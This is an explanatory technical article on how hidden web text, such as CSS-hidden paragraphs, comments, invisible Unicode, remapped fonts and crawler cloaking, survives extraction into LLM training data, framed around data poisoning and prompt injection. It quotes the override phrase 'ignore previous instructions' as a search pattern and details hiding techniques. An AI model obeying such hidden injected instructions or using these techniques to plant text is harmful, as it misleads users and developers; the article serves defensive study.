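# Hidden web page text in AI training data: differences between what browsers show and what extraction tools keep

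## How a web page becomes training text

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly on text that software extracts from web pages. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that has copied samples of the web since 2008 and gives the copies away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study cited on Common Crawl's *About* page, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Common Crawl is still adding to the collection, and its November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages, according to its *Blog*.

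A server sends a web page as code, and a browser builds the display from that code. Extraction tools take training text from the code, usually without building the display. The training text can therefore include sentences that no visitor saw and omit sentences that every visitor saw.

### Code, tree and screen

HTML, short for HyperText Markup Language, is the notation in which servers send web pages. It is plain text with tags in angle brackets that mark what each piece is, so that `<p>` opens a paragraph and `</p>` closes it. Here is a small page for an invented library:

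```html
<html>
  <head>
    <title>Elm Street Library</title>
    <style>.old { display: none }</style>
  </head>
  <body>
    <h1>Opening hours</h1>
    <p>The library opens at nine.</p>
    <p class="old">The library opens at ten.</p>
    <p id="notice"></p>
    <script>
      document.getElementById("notice").textContent = "Closed on Friday.";
    </script>
  </body>
</html>
```

A browser first parses the code, reading the characters in order and building a tree. Each pair of tags becomes an element, and an element inside another becomes a branch of it. The words are stored in text nodes at the ends of the branches. "Opening hours" is a text node under the heading, and each of the two sentences about opening times is a text node under its own paragraph. Nothing about the text nodes themselves distinguishes those two sentences.

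What appears on screen also depends on stylesheets and scripts. A stylesheet, written in a language called CSS, is a list of rules that set the colour, size and position of elements and whether they appear at all. The one rule in this page removes every element of the class "old" from the display. Visitors therefore don't see "The library opens at ten", perhaps left over from last winter's timetable, but its text node stays in the tree. A script is a program, nearly always in JavaScript, that the browser runs and that can add, change or delete parts of the tree. The script here fills the empty paragraph with "Closed on Friday." Stylesheets and scripts can sit inside the HTML, as these do, or in separate files that the browser must fetch from addresses given in the HTML.

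The visitor sees the heading, the nine o'clock opening and the Friday closure. These make up the page's rendered text, the words a browser displays after applying styles, layout and scripts. A program that ignored the stylesheet and script and collected the words in headings and paragraphs would return the heading and both the nine o'clock and ten o'clock openings, but not the Friday closure. The ten o'clock sentence is unseen text, meaning text in a page's code that an ordinary sighted visitor does not see, for whatever reason. A model trained on the program's output would get contradictory opening hours, even though nobody has attacked the page.

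### Static and rendered crawls

A crawler is a program that downloads pages in bulk. In a static crawl, it saves the HTML as the server sends it, without running scripts. In a rendered crawl, it loads each page in an automated browser, lets the scripts run and saves the result. A rendered copy of the library page would have the Friday notice in place, while a static copy would have an empty paragraph there and contain the notice only in program code.

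Rendering takes more work, since every page needs a running browser and all the page's separate files. In 2019, the Internet Archive moved its save-on-request service to Brozzler, a crawler that drives a browser, but kept the older Heritrix for its large crawls, according to slides by Weigle (2023). Rendering also doesn't remove hidden text by itself. After the scripts have run, the tree still contains "The library opens at ten", and a tool has to check whether the stylesheet hides that paragraph before leaving the sentence out.

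Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, makes static crawls. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl said that CCBot never sends cookies and "will have no idea that there is a paywall" if the paywall works only through JavaScript (reply to Nayak, 2025, *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*).

Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, described news sites that send the whole article and then run code to hide it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, never runs that code, and Reisner estimated that the archive holds millions of such articles. Common Crawl replied that it does not go "behind paywalls", log in to sites or evade access restrictions. Both accounts can be true, because the server sent the full text to anyone who requested the page and only a script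 in the browser hid it. If Reisner's estimate is right, the archive contains a great deal of text that most visitors could not read, even though nobody planted it.

A crawl can also miss text that a browser shows, because many modern sites send almost no text and use a script to build the page. Such content "archives as an empty shell", according to *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, a summary of Common Crawl's guide for site owners by the marketing agency Relevant Audience.

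### What Common Crawl stores

Common Crawl publishes each crawl in three types of file. WARC files hold the server's raw response, meaning the HTML and the technical headers sent with it. WAT files hold metadata such as links. The Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel notes in the slides *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023) that they also hold attributes such as alt text, the written description attached to an image. WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has extracted from the HTML.

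Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide illustrates the formats with Wikipedia's article on Saturn. The HTML in the WARC example is 634,511 bytes, while the plain text in the WET example, from a capture made a year earlier, is 80,489 bytes. The text opens with the page title, followed by "Jump to content", "Main menu", "move to sidebar", "hide" and a list of menu entries. Nagel says WET files drop the markup but keep navigation, headers and footers. The crawler also cuts content off at 5 MiB, a limit that was 1 MiB until March 2025, according to a notice in Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024).

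Working out what an archived page looked like also requires its stylesheets and scripts. The archive includes those written into the HTML, but Common Crawl's statements conflict on whether it includes those in separate files. In *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc*, Nagel replied to a beginner's question from Shawn (2019) that Common Crawl archives only the HTML, without the images, JavaScript and CSS that determine a page's appearance. The 2023 slides repeat that it does not capture these "page dependencies". Yet Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026) states that the archive "does include linked CSS". Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez (2026) are more guarded in *Colour Contrast on the Web*, the paper behind that post. They left external stylesheets out of their analysis and explained that including them would take additional index lookups and separate fetches from the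 archive.

The most likely way to reconcile these statements is that the archive contains some stylesheets as separate items, because the crawler found their addresses, but CCBot does not try to collect the files belonging to each page. An older count fits this explanation. Apache Tika, a project that builds software for detecting file types, listed the ten most common types in the September 2018 crawl. HTML and the closely related XHTML made up about 2.8 billion items, the tenth type had 470,624, and neither CSS nor JavaScript was in the top ten. Even if the newer statement is right, a page's WARC record does not contain its external stylesheets.

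Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez retrieved 428 homepages of heavily crawled sites and found no colour styling anywhere in the HTML of 188 of them, probably because those sites keep their styles in separate files or add them by script. Colour rules are not the same as rules that hide text, but a site that keeps its colours in a separate file is likely to keep its hiding rules there too, so those would also be missing from the HTML.

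### From archive to training set

An extractor is a program that turns a page's HTML into plain text, called the extracted text, usually while trying to keep the main content and drop menus and advertisements. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes extraction as one of the first steps in building a training set, needed because raw HTML is full of material such as "navigation bars, hidden elements, and visual styling". Some training sets are built from the ready-made WET files, while developers of many newer ones run their own extractor on the WARC files.

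The stages after extraction work on plain text and a little metadata, such as the page's address. If the extractor keeps "The library opens at ten", the output doesn't record that a stylesheet hid the sentence on the page.

Extraction and the filters after it make up the curation pipeline, which turns a crawl into a training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt such a pipeline from the published tools behind Dolma 3, an open training set that draws 97% of its available documents from Common Crawl. Simple rules first reject pages from blocked addresses, documents of the wrong length, and text with odd word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. The library page would probably fail on length, so suppose that several hundred words of news and events surround the opening hours. A language filter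 then keeps a document only if a classifier gives it a probability above 0.65 of being English and it contains at least two stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Next, a quality classifier scores the document, and the score needed to pass depends on the topic. Another filter removes duplicates, such as the extra copies of a notice that appears on a thousand sites.

These filters keep or reject whole documents, so whether a single sentence is kept depends mostly on the rest of the page. A stray line on a well-written page will probably pass. The choice of extractor also affects which pages pass. Li and colleagues ran the same filters on the output of three extractors, and only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor.

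In training, the developer's software splits the surviving text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the model, so that the model gets better at predicting each token from those before it. The model doesn't keep a list of pages, so the library's ten o'clock sentence can affect the model only through small changes to those weights.

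### Data poisoning and the people involved

Data poisoning means placing text in training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. Graf and colleagues describe two broad aims. An attacker may want to use the model to influence its users, for instance by making it favour one company's products or repeat a false claim, or to damage the model itself, for instance by making it produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase comes up.

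The attacker has to control at least part of a page. A site's owner controls all of its code, including the stylesheet. A visitor who posts a comment controls only a few lines of text and, on most sites, can change little or nothing about how they look. Hiding a sentence usually takes more control than publishing one. The comments that Graf and colleagues study are visible.

Visitors and the site's moderators look at the page, and a researcher may too when checking where some training data came from. The developer who runs the pipeline may never open the page, and often relies on another organisation's crawl. The model receives whatever text is left at the end of the pipeline.

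Graf and colleagues describe an attacker who can run publicly released filtering tools on a draft before posting it, but who has no access to the developer's code, data or model and does not know which pages a crawler will fetch. The attacker therefore cannot be sure that text planted on a page will end up in the finished training set. The chance that it does is called the inclusion probability.

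### Training time and answer time

A language model can also receive text from a web page after training, when an assistant searches the web or opens a link to answer a question. Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, tells site owners that "train and retrieve" has replaced "index and rank".

Most published work on hidden web text concerns retrieval. In the usual attack, known as prompt injection, a page contains an instruction that visitors do not see, and an assistant that retrieves the page follows it as if it came from the user. The text has to get past the tool that fetched the page, but it is not screened by a quality classifier or diluted by billions of other documents, so one page can be enough, and the effect is immediate. Text aimed at training has to pass every stage of the pipeline and then shift a model's weights, and no one can observe the result for months.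 If it succeeds, the effect reaches every user of the model and remains even if the page is removed. A successful prompt injection is therefore poor evidence that the same text would poison a model through training.

The same text can reach models by both routes. Sites publish files named llms.txt as guides for language models. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few. Whoever wrote the injections was presumably targeting assistants, but the text is now in an archive that developers use for training.

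### The claim in four premises

The claim that unseen text gives an attacker a practical and hard-to-notice way to poison a language model rests on four premises.

1. **Extractors keep unseen text.** If the common tools dropped it reliably, the attack would end at extraction. A static crawl makes that difficult, because the rule that hides a sentence may be in a file the extractor never receives.
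2. **The text survives filtering.** The filters were not built to find hidden words, but they may remove the pages that carry them, or text that reads unnaturally.
3. **Enough survives to matter.** This depends on the inclusion probability, on how many pages the attacker can reach and on how much poison a model needs, for which Graf and colleagues take 250 documents as a working figure.
4. **Reviewers look at something else.** Someone who checks a page in a browser sees its rendered text, while the model trains on its extracted text. If reviewers examined the extracted text instead, hiding a sentence from visitors would not hide it from them.

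## What counts as visible text, and the kinds of text a visitor does not see

Comparing what a visitor reads with what a model trains on requires a text version of what the visitor sees. Browsers can produce text from a page in two ways. Every element on the page has a textContent property, which contains all the text inside it. HTML elements also have an innerText property, which contains the text "as rendered". WHATWG's *Semantics, structure, and APIs of HTML documents*, a chapter of the HTML Standard that browser makers follow, defines innerText as a step-by-step procedure. Microsoft's *HTMLElement*, a reference page for programmers, describes it as roughly what users would get if they highlighted the element and copied it.

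The procedure was written long after browsers began supporting the innerText property. According to the blog Eyes Above The Waves (2016), Microsoft added innerText to Internet Explorer 5.5 or earlier without specifying how it should work, the makers of WebKit (Safari's engine) added an incompatible version, and Firefox's developers left it out for years. Browsers still handle some of the cases below differently.

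### One page, two texts

Here is a second page from the invented Elm Street Library, with one false sentence in it:

```html
<body>
  <!-- Take this page down in July. -->
  <h1>Summer book sale</h1>
  <p>The sale is on Saturday.</p>
  <p style="display: none">The library owns a giraffe.</p>
  <img src="stall.jpg" alt="A table of paperbacks">
</body>
```

A browser produces textContent by joining the text nodes in the tree in order, ignoring styles. For this page, textContent contains the heading, the sentence about Saturday and the giraffe. It leaves out the comment, which the tree stores as a different kind of node, and the alt text, which is an attribute of the image. But it includes program code, so on the library's opening-hours page, the textContent of the body would contain the JavaScript that writes the Friday notice.

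For innerText, the browser first checks whether the element is "being rendered". The standard's definition, quoted in a Mozilla bug report, is that the element has a layout box, the area a browser sets aside for it on the page. The browser then collects the text of every part of the element that has a box and whose visibility is "visible". It applies the stylesheet's rules on spaces and capital letters, and puts line breaks between paragraphs and tabs between table cells. For the book sale page, the result is "Summer book sale" and "The sale is on Saturday." The paragraph about the giraffe is left out because `display: none` leaves it without a box.

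If `opacity: 0` replaces `display: none`, the paragraph becomes fully transparent. The visitor sees a blank gap, but innerText now includes the sentence because a transparent paragraph still has a box. Google's *getter tests*, a file of small checks for innerText, require this result. They also require innerText to keep text inside a box of zero width or height whose overflow is cut off, although a developer noted in the file that Chrome skips such text. In the bug report *HTMLElement.innerText should return the content of a clipped box*, zalan (2022) argued that WebKit's handling of such text was based on a misreading of the standard.

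The result also depends on which element a program reads. With `display: none` back in place, the innerText of the whole body omits the giraffe, but the innerText of the giraffe's own paragraph is "The library owns a giraffe." Under the standard, innerText returns the element's textContent when the element itself is not rendered, which WHATWG warns "can produce surprising results". A program that reads innerText one paragraph at a time would therefore pick up the sentence. With `visibility: hidden` instead, the program would get an empty string for that paragraph.

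The standard prescribes the same fallback for any program that does not process CSS. Most extraction tools do not process it, so even one that followed the innerText procedure exactly would return the giraffe.

### A test based on pixels

Web accessibility specialists use a stricter test. W3C's *Examples of Visible*, from the consortium that publishes many of the web's standards, defines content as visible if making it fully transparent would change any pixel on the screen or in a part of the page the visitor can scroll to. The giraffe at zero opacity fails this test because it is already transparent. Text also fails if it is the same colour as its background, has a size of zero, is pushed past the left edge of the page or is underneath an opaque picture.

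*Visible text*, a definition from the accessibility software company Siteimprove, uses such a test to build a string. It joins the characters of all visible text nodes in tree order and leaves out the invisible nodes, sometimes putting a space in place of one.

The pixel test counts text as visible even if nobody would notice the few pixels it changes, as with very pale grey words on white or letters one pixel high. When Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems, they prioritised text with low contrast, a near-zero font size or `display: none` for manual review. The pixel test also doesn't show whether a visitor sees the same letters that are in the code, because some fonts draw different ones.

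The visible text of a page is therefore most usefully defined as what a sighted reader could copy down while scrolling through one rendering of it. A rendering is the page as one browser displays it at one moment, in a window of a certain size, after certain clicks, and with whatever the server sent that time. Programs can approximate this text by computing innerText or running the pixel test.

### Clicks, screen readers and window sizes

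Text below the fold, meaning below the bottom edge of the window when the page opens, counts as visible because the visitor only has to scroll to see it. But some pages download more items only as the visitor scrolls, and the text of those items is not in the tree until then.

Text in collapsed menus and inactive tabs is harder to classify. A page often contains the text of all its tabs and hides all but one with `display: none`. The hidden text fails both tests when the page first loads, but a visitor can read it by clicking a tab. A static crawl includes tab text that is in the HTML. If a script instead fetches the text when a visitor clicks, neither a static crawl nor an automated browser that never clicks will get it.

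Some text is only for people who use a screen reader, a program that speaks the page aloud. In Common Crawl's sample text from Wikipedia, the words "Jump to content" come right after the title. They belong to a link that lets these visitors and people navigating by keyboard skip the menus, and sighted visitors with a mouse normally don't see it. A screen reader works from the accessibility tree, a parallel version of the page that the browser builds for such software. `display: none` and `visibility: hidden` remove text from that tree, but transparency and off-screen positioning do not, so a screen reader would speak the transparent giraffe. W3C's *Content has alternative for visual reference*, a draft testing rule, covers text that is "either visible or included in the accessibility tree", and treats the two as separate conditions.

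Sighted visitors see the photograph of the book stall if it loads. If it doesn't, the browser normally displays the alt text, "A table of paperbacks", in its place. In both cases, the HTML is the same and innerText omits the description.

Phones and desktops often get the same HTML with different styles. A stylesheet can contain one set of rules for narrow windows and another for wide ones, and many sites include two copies of their menu and hide one at each width. textContent includes both copies. Window size can also affect whether visitors see text deliberately placed off-screen, which W3C notes might show up on a larger device or a longer page.

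Two visits with the same browser can also produce different text, because sites rotate advertisements, update headlines and test different versions of a page on different visitors. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured this variation by fetching each page several times as an ordinary Chrome browser. A comparison that ignored it would have flagged 7.2% of sites as treating a visitor differently when the differences were due only to chance.

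A web page has no single rendered version to compare with the extracted text. Strictly, text is unseen if it appears in none of the renderings an ordinary visitor could reach, and nobody can check them all. In practice, a finding that visitors do not see a sentence means that the sentence did not appear in the renderings someone tried.

### Ordinary reasons for hiding text

In most of the cases so far, text is hidden for convenience. Hartman (2007), in *innerText doesn't return display:none or visibility:hidden text*, gives another example, from a table with wiki-style links. The cell shows "June 2, 2005", but the code also contains "02005-06-02" just before it, under `display: none`. The hidden string is probably there so that the table sorts by date rather than alphabetically by month. An extractor that ignores styles would output the date twice, once in each form.

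Hidden text is also common on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) covers 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments there. After filtering, 4.9 million of them, or 3.4%, contained hidden text, almost all of it in HTML comments. Some markers on the site are hidden by design and are not instructions to an AI agent.

Some people hide text specifically because of language models, and their aims also differ. *ExpShield* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that writers add invisible characters or CSS-hidden text to their own pages, so that a model trained on them is less likely to memorise and repeat the original. The blog post *How I Rickrolled an AI* describes hiding an invented historian in a page about George Washington to find out which AI tools were copying the page. This second case is closer to poisoning, since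 the hidden statements were false and at least one summarising tool presented them as fact.

The code looks much the same in all these cases. The rule that hides the sort key would also hide a planted lie, so someone who knows only that a page contains unseen text can tell very little about its author's intentions, and has to read the text to judge them.

### Text that browsers never display

Some unseen text is harder to recognise than others, depending on what hides it. A program can recognise a comment from the HTML alone, but it needs the stylesheet to recognise a transparent paragraph and the finished layout to recognise a paragraph covered by another element. It has to request a page again as an ordinary browser to find out whether the first version was served only to crawlers.

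HTML comments are the clearest example of text a visitor does not see. Everything between the opening and closing comment marks becomes a comment node, which browsers never display. If a page shows the marks as example text instead of using them as code, as programming tutorials do, visitors see the "comment" like any other text.

Attributes hold text inside a tag. Examples include alt text and aria-label, a name that only assistive software uses. Authors can also invent attributes whose names begin with "data-", which WHATWG reserves for information "private to the page or application", such as the length of a song in a playlist. Metadata, which is usually in the head of the page, includes the description that a search engine may show under a link and structured data such as a product's price. The page title is only partly hidden, because visitors see it on the browser tab but not on the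 page.

A noscript block contains a message for browsers that do not run scripts, typically a request to turn on JavaScript. A browser that runs scripts doesn't parse the elements inside the block. An extraction tool that doesn't run scripts may parse them like any other part of the page, so the request can end up in the extracted text even though hardly any visitors see it.

Scripts and stylesheets stay off the screen only because a browser's built-in styles hide them. Google's tests include a script element with `display: block`, and its code should appear as text.

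With every page, the server also sends headers, which are technical lines outside the HTML that the browser uses but does not display. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 9,676 pages. Site operators had placed 9,731 of the instructions themselves, including 5,408 in headers. Across all their data, which included two further sources, about 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers do not render, such as headers, comments and metadata.

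These figures describe text that matched a list of phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they can't be applied to unseen text in general. They are still relevant to training. Instructions in headers would normally stay in the archive and not reach the training data, because extractors work on the HTML.

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built test pages that hid text in eight places: a comment, a script, a meta description, alt text, an aria-label, an encoded attribute, a block under `display: none` and a block at zero opacity. Only the two blocks need a style rule to hide them.

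### Text hidden by style

`display: none` removes an element and everything inside it from the page layout, so the surrounding content fills the space. `visibility: hidden` leaves the space blank, but an element inside can still be shown if it is set to `visibility: visible`. When text is hidden through opacity, colour or size, the browser still draws it, but visitors can't see it.

A static tool can find these rules most easily in an element's own style attribute, as with the giraffe, but they may also be in a style block at the top of the page or in a separate file. HTML also has a `hidden` attribute, and WHATWG tells authors to use it instead of the style attribute to hide and show content. If everyone followed this rule, fewer hidden passages would depend on CSS, but the sort key in Hartman's table does what the standard forbids.

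Colour is harder to check than the other properties because the text's colour may come from one rule, while the background may come from a photograph or from another rule on an element several levels further out. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper about a detector for hidden prompts, gives the example of black text on a black page, which a search for white text would miss.

Accessibility checks may also miss text hidden by its colour. W3C's *Text has minimum contrast* is a rule for finding text that is too faint to read. It doesn't apply when the text and background are the same colour, because such text does not count as a "visual presentation of text". A checker built on this rule would report pale grey text on a white background but not white text on the same background.

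### Text off screen, clipped or covered

Position can hide text that has a normal colour and size. An author can place a paragraph thousands of pixels to the left of the page, where visitors can't scroll to it. An author can also put text in a box too small to hold it and add a rule that cuts off the overflow. *PhantomLint* also describes placing an image over text.

Sites use all of these methods for ordinary purposes. A picture carousel keeps its next slides off to one side, a "read more" button enlarges a box that had cut off the rest of a review, and a cookie notice covers part of the article until the visitor dismisses it.

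No single property marks cut-off or covered text as hidden. Whether a box 200 pixels high cuts off its text depends on the length of the text and the width of the window, so a program has to compute the layout with the right fonts and a particular window size. For covered text, it must also work out which element lies on top and whether that element is opaque. Chen and colleagues computed styles in a browser and put text with `display: none`, `visibility: hidden`, zero opacity, zero font size or off-screen placement into a separate "hidden view". Their list doesn't mention matching colours or covering images.

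### Invisible and misleading characters

Unicode, the standard that nearly all web pages use, assigns a number called a code point to each character, and some code points have no visible shape. The zero-width space, for example, marks a place where a line may break. The title of *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,000 invisible characters, and the paper also includes a string that looks like "123" but contains 100 characters.

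Most invisible characters don't represent letters, but they change how software processes the words around them. A zero-width space inside "giraffe" can split the word into unfamiliar pieces when a model's software divides the text into tokens. Boucher and colleagues found that a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but none when they added 250 invisible characters to the phrase.

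Unicode's tag characters include an invisible counterpart for each English letter, so a visible paragraph can contain a complete hidden message. Neither innerText nor the pixel test is designed to catch this, because both work on elements or text nodes, and the paragraph around the message is visible.

Boucher and colleagues describe three related tricks in which the reader sees text that does not match the code:

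- **Homoglyphs** are different characters that look alike, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". When Boucher and colleagues put the Cyrillic letter into "paypal", Google Translate turned the word into the Russian for "father".
- **Reordering** uses the control characters that let Arabic or Hebrew, which run from right to left, share a line with English. With one of these characters in front, an account number stored as 4321 appears as 1234.
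- **Deletion** uses characters such as the backspace, which in some programs wipe out their neighbours on the screen while both remain in the data.

Websites often leave invisible characters in place. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 130 of them in posts and documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. All 130 could be recovered from all four sites, whether by copying the text or by reading the page source, although the source sometimes held them in a converted form. In PDF files, only 20 remained both invisible and recoverable.

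The innerText and textContent properties can differ here as well. A user of a Firefox-related browser, nipp2222, reported in *innerText doesn't return some characters which textContent does return* that innerText dropped certain direction marks. Mozilla had not confirmed the report.

### Fonts that show other letters

A code point is a number, and the shape on the screen comes from a font. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, define a font as a file that contains character codes, their shapes (called glyphs) and a mapping between the two. In the common TrueType format, the mapping is a sum for each run of consecutive codes:

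glyph index = offset + character code

In their example, the exclamation mark has code 33 and its run has an offset of 65,508. Their sum, 65,541, wraps round at 65,536 to give 5, so the computer draws the font's glyph number 5. If the font's maker changes the offset, the same code selects a different shape, so the code for "a" might appear as "b".

Web pages can supply their own fonts, so a page's author can choose which shape is displayed for each character code. The visitor reads the shapes, while an extractor, a screen reader and the clipboard use the codes. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) applies this method to PDFs of research papers, where copying innocent-looking text or passing it to a model produces a different, hidden instruction.

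Every definition above fails for font substitution except the one that refers to a person. The text has a box, so innerText includes it. Making the text transparent would change pixels, so the pixel test counts it as visible. Siteimprove's definition then returns the node's characters, not the ones the visitor read. Only a program that recognises letters in an image of the page, as scanning software does, would get the text the visitor read.

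Some harmless icon fonts similarly draw a small picture in place of a word, so the code may contain "shopping_cart" where the visitor sees a trolley.

### Text that scripts add or remove

Even a crawler that renders pages captures text added by a script, such as the library's Friday notice, only if the script runs without a click and finishes before the crawler saves the page.

A paywall script can hide an article from non-subscribers by deleting it from the DOM tree, which leaves it only in a static copy of the page, or by setting it to `display: none`, which leaves it in a rendered copy too. In the second case, the HTML the server sent doesn't show that the article is hidden, and the complete stylesheets may not either, because the script adds the rule only when it runs.

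### Pages that differ for crawlers

In every case so far, the visitor's browser and the crawler receive the same code, but with cloaking the server sends them different pages. Website owners developed cloaking about two decades ago to mislead search engines, which forbid it.

A server has to infer what is requesting a page. Chen and colleagues list the clues it can use: the visiting program's declared name, its network address, technical traces such as whether it runs JavaScript, and its behaviour over time. In October 2026 they fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites under 15 declared identities and compared each result with what an otherwise identical Chrome browser received at nearly the same moment.

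When requests used the name of CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, 25.3% of sites refused them and 3.9% returned altered text. The method also flagged altered text on 0.9% of sites when Chrome was compared with itself, and on 2.9% for an invented robot with an unfamiliar name, so most of the alteration is unrelated to AI.

The refusal figure may overstate how often sites refuse the real CCBot, because the requests came from a university network and some sites refuse requests that falsely claim to come from a known crawler. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real page fetcher request pages that their imitation of it had been refused, and the real fetcher received 77% of them. They did not run this check for CCBot.

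Only four sites sent AI identities text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. On three of them, the text was documentation for coding agents or a note to AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in the page it sent to every AI identity, but not in the page it sent to Chrome or an imitation of Google's search crawler. CCBot was one of those AI identities, so this kind of advertising could enter a training archive without any reader of the site having seen it.

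Of 77 sites whose pages matched a list of phrases typical of text for AI readers, 76 sent the same text to ordinary browsers.

Some sites have legitimate reasons to send crawlers and other programs a different version of a page than they send browsers. A site that builds its pages with scripts may send crawlers a version with the text already filled in, a practice called prerendering. Other sites offer a plain-text version in Markdown format to any program that requests one.

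A cloaked page is one whose server sends crawlers different text from what it sends visitors. The crawler's text can be large, black and in the middle of the page, so checking that copy for hidden text would not reveal the cloaking. To detect it, someone has to fetch the page again as an ordinary visitor and compare the two copies, allowing for normal variation between visits.

### Visible words that go missing

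Stylesheets can add words as well as hide them. If the library's stylesheet put "Cancelled:" in front of the sentence about the sale, visitors would read "Cancelled: The sale is on Saturday." Both textContent and innerText would still give "The sale is on Saturday." A model trained on either version would learn the opposite of what the page showed, even though no text was hidden.

The same goes for the automatic numbers in a list, so an instruction to "repeat step 3" may refer to a number that is missing from the text. Stylesheets can also rearrange items on the screen, while innerText keeps them in the order of the HTML.

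Other visible words are outside the page's main tree. Text in an embedded frame belongs to a separate document with its own address. Some components keep their text in a shadow tree, a private branch that the browser displays but innerText omits. Words in a photograph or a drawing made by a script are only pixels. innerText also omits the contents of form fields.

Custom fonts can also show visitors text that scrapers miss. *How I Rickrolled an AI* mentions pages whose code contains gibberish that a custom font displays as a readable article, so a scraper collects only the gibberish. Extractors also sometimes mistakenly remove part of an article along with the menus.

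In the table below, the two crawl columns show whether the saved copy of the page contains the text. They don't show whether an extractor then keeps it.

| Kind of text | Sighted visitor | Screen reader | Static crawler | Rendered crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Metadata and data- attributes | No, except the title on the tab | Page title only | Yes | Yes |
| Alt text | Only if the image fails | Yes | Yes, as an attribute | Yes, as an attribute |
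| aria-label | No | Yes | Yes, as an attribute | Yes, as an attribute |
| noscript message | Only with scripts off | Only with scripts off | Yes | Yes, as unparsed code |
| `display: none` or `visibility: hidden` | No | Normally no | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent, background-coloured or tiny text | No, or barely | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Off-screen, clipped or covered text | No | Usually | Yes | Yes |
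| Collapsed menu or tab | After a click | After opening it | If the HTML includes it | If it loads without a click |
| Invisible characters | No | Varies | Yes | Yes |
| Custom font with altered letters | Reads the shapes | Speaks the codes | Codes | Codes |
| Text added by a script | Yes | Yes | No, or only inside program code | If the script finishes in time |
| Text deleted by a script | No | No | Yes | No |
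| Page sent only to crawlers | No | No | If the server recognises the crawler | If the server recognises the crawler |
| Words written by a stylesheet | Yes | Usually | Only inside the stylesheet, if saved | Only inside the stylesheet, if saved |
| Words inside an image | Yes | Only through alt text | No | No |

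## What extraction tools keep and discard

Most extractors try to separate an article from its menus and advertisements, a task that only partly overlaps with separating visible text from hidden text. Extractors try to remove menus even though they are usually visible. A hidden sentence in the middle of an article may have the length, wording and position of text that extractors try to keep. Whether a tool keeps that sentence depends on the evidence it uses, and most tools use little or no evidence about visibility.

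### Tools that keep almost all text

Beautiful Soup is a package that many Python programmers use to read web pages. Its get_text function works much like textContent, so it also returns the sentence about the giraffe from the library's book sale page. Unlike textContent, recent versions of get_text normally leave out the code in scripts and style blocks. The function does not identify the main content, so menus and footers stay in unless the programmer deletes them first.

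Common Crawl's WET conversion also keeps at least some of the text that stylesheets hide. Its Wikipedia sample includes the hidden "Jump to content" link.

The Google researchers who built C4, an early and widely used training set, started from WET files and kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. That rule would delete "Jump to content" but keep "The library owns a giraffe." They also deleted every line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages had warnings asking visitors to turn it on. Sites often put those warnings in noscript blocks, so this second rule removed a common kind of unseen text by its wording.

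The browser Lynx displays pages as plain text in a terminal window. It ignores stylesheets, runs no JavaScript and prints alt text in place of images. Someone reading the book sale page in Lynx would see the giraffe sentence and the description of the paperbacks along with the rest, so all of it is rendered text for that reader.

According to Li and colleagues, Nemotron-CC-Math, a collection of mathematical web pages, was built using lynx and Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft. A language model that tidies lynx's output can delete an out-of-place sentence, such as one about a giraffe on a page about algebra. But lynx prints hidden and visible sentences in the same way, so the model can judge a sentence only by its wording and context.

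### jusText: length, links and common words

jusText divides a page into blocks, roughly one per paragraph, and classifies each as content or boilerplate, the usual name for repeated material such as menus and copyright notices. It uses the length of the block, its link density (the share of its characters that belong to links) and its stop word density (the share of its words that are stop words). With the original program's default settings for English, the rules are roughly these:

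1. A block with a link density above 0.2 is bad.
2. A block of fewer than 70 characters is bad if it contains any link, and otherwise "short".
3. A longer block is bad if its stop word density is below 0.30.
4. A block of more than 200 characters with a stop word density of at least 0.32 is good.
5. Any other block is "near-good".

The program then classifies the short and near-good blocks according to their neighbours. Docs.rs' *justext 0.1.1*, the documentation for a version in the programming language Rust, also describes this step. A short block between two blocks of the same class, good or bad, takes that class. A near-good block becomes bad only if it has bad text on both sides.

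The sentence "The library opens at ten." has 25 characters, so jusText classes it as short. No block on the opening-hours page printed earlier is long enough to be good, so jusText would discard everything, including the hours that visitors can see. It would keep the same sentence if it stood between two long paragraphs of library news. A longer hidden notice depends less on its neighbours. For example, "The library opens at ten in winter, and it closes at five on the days when there is no evening class." has about 100 characters, and 12 of its 21 words are stop words, a density of 0.57, which makes it near-good.

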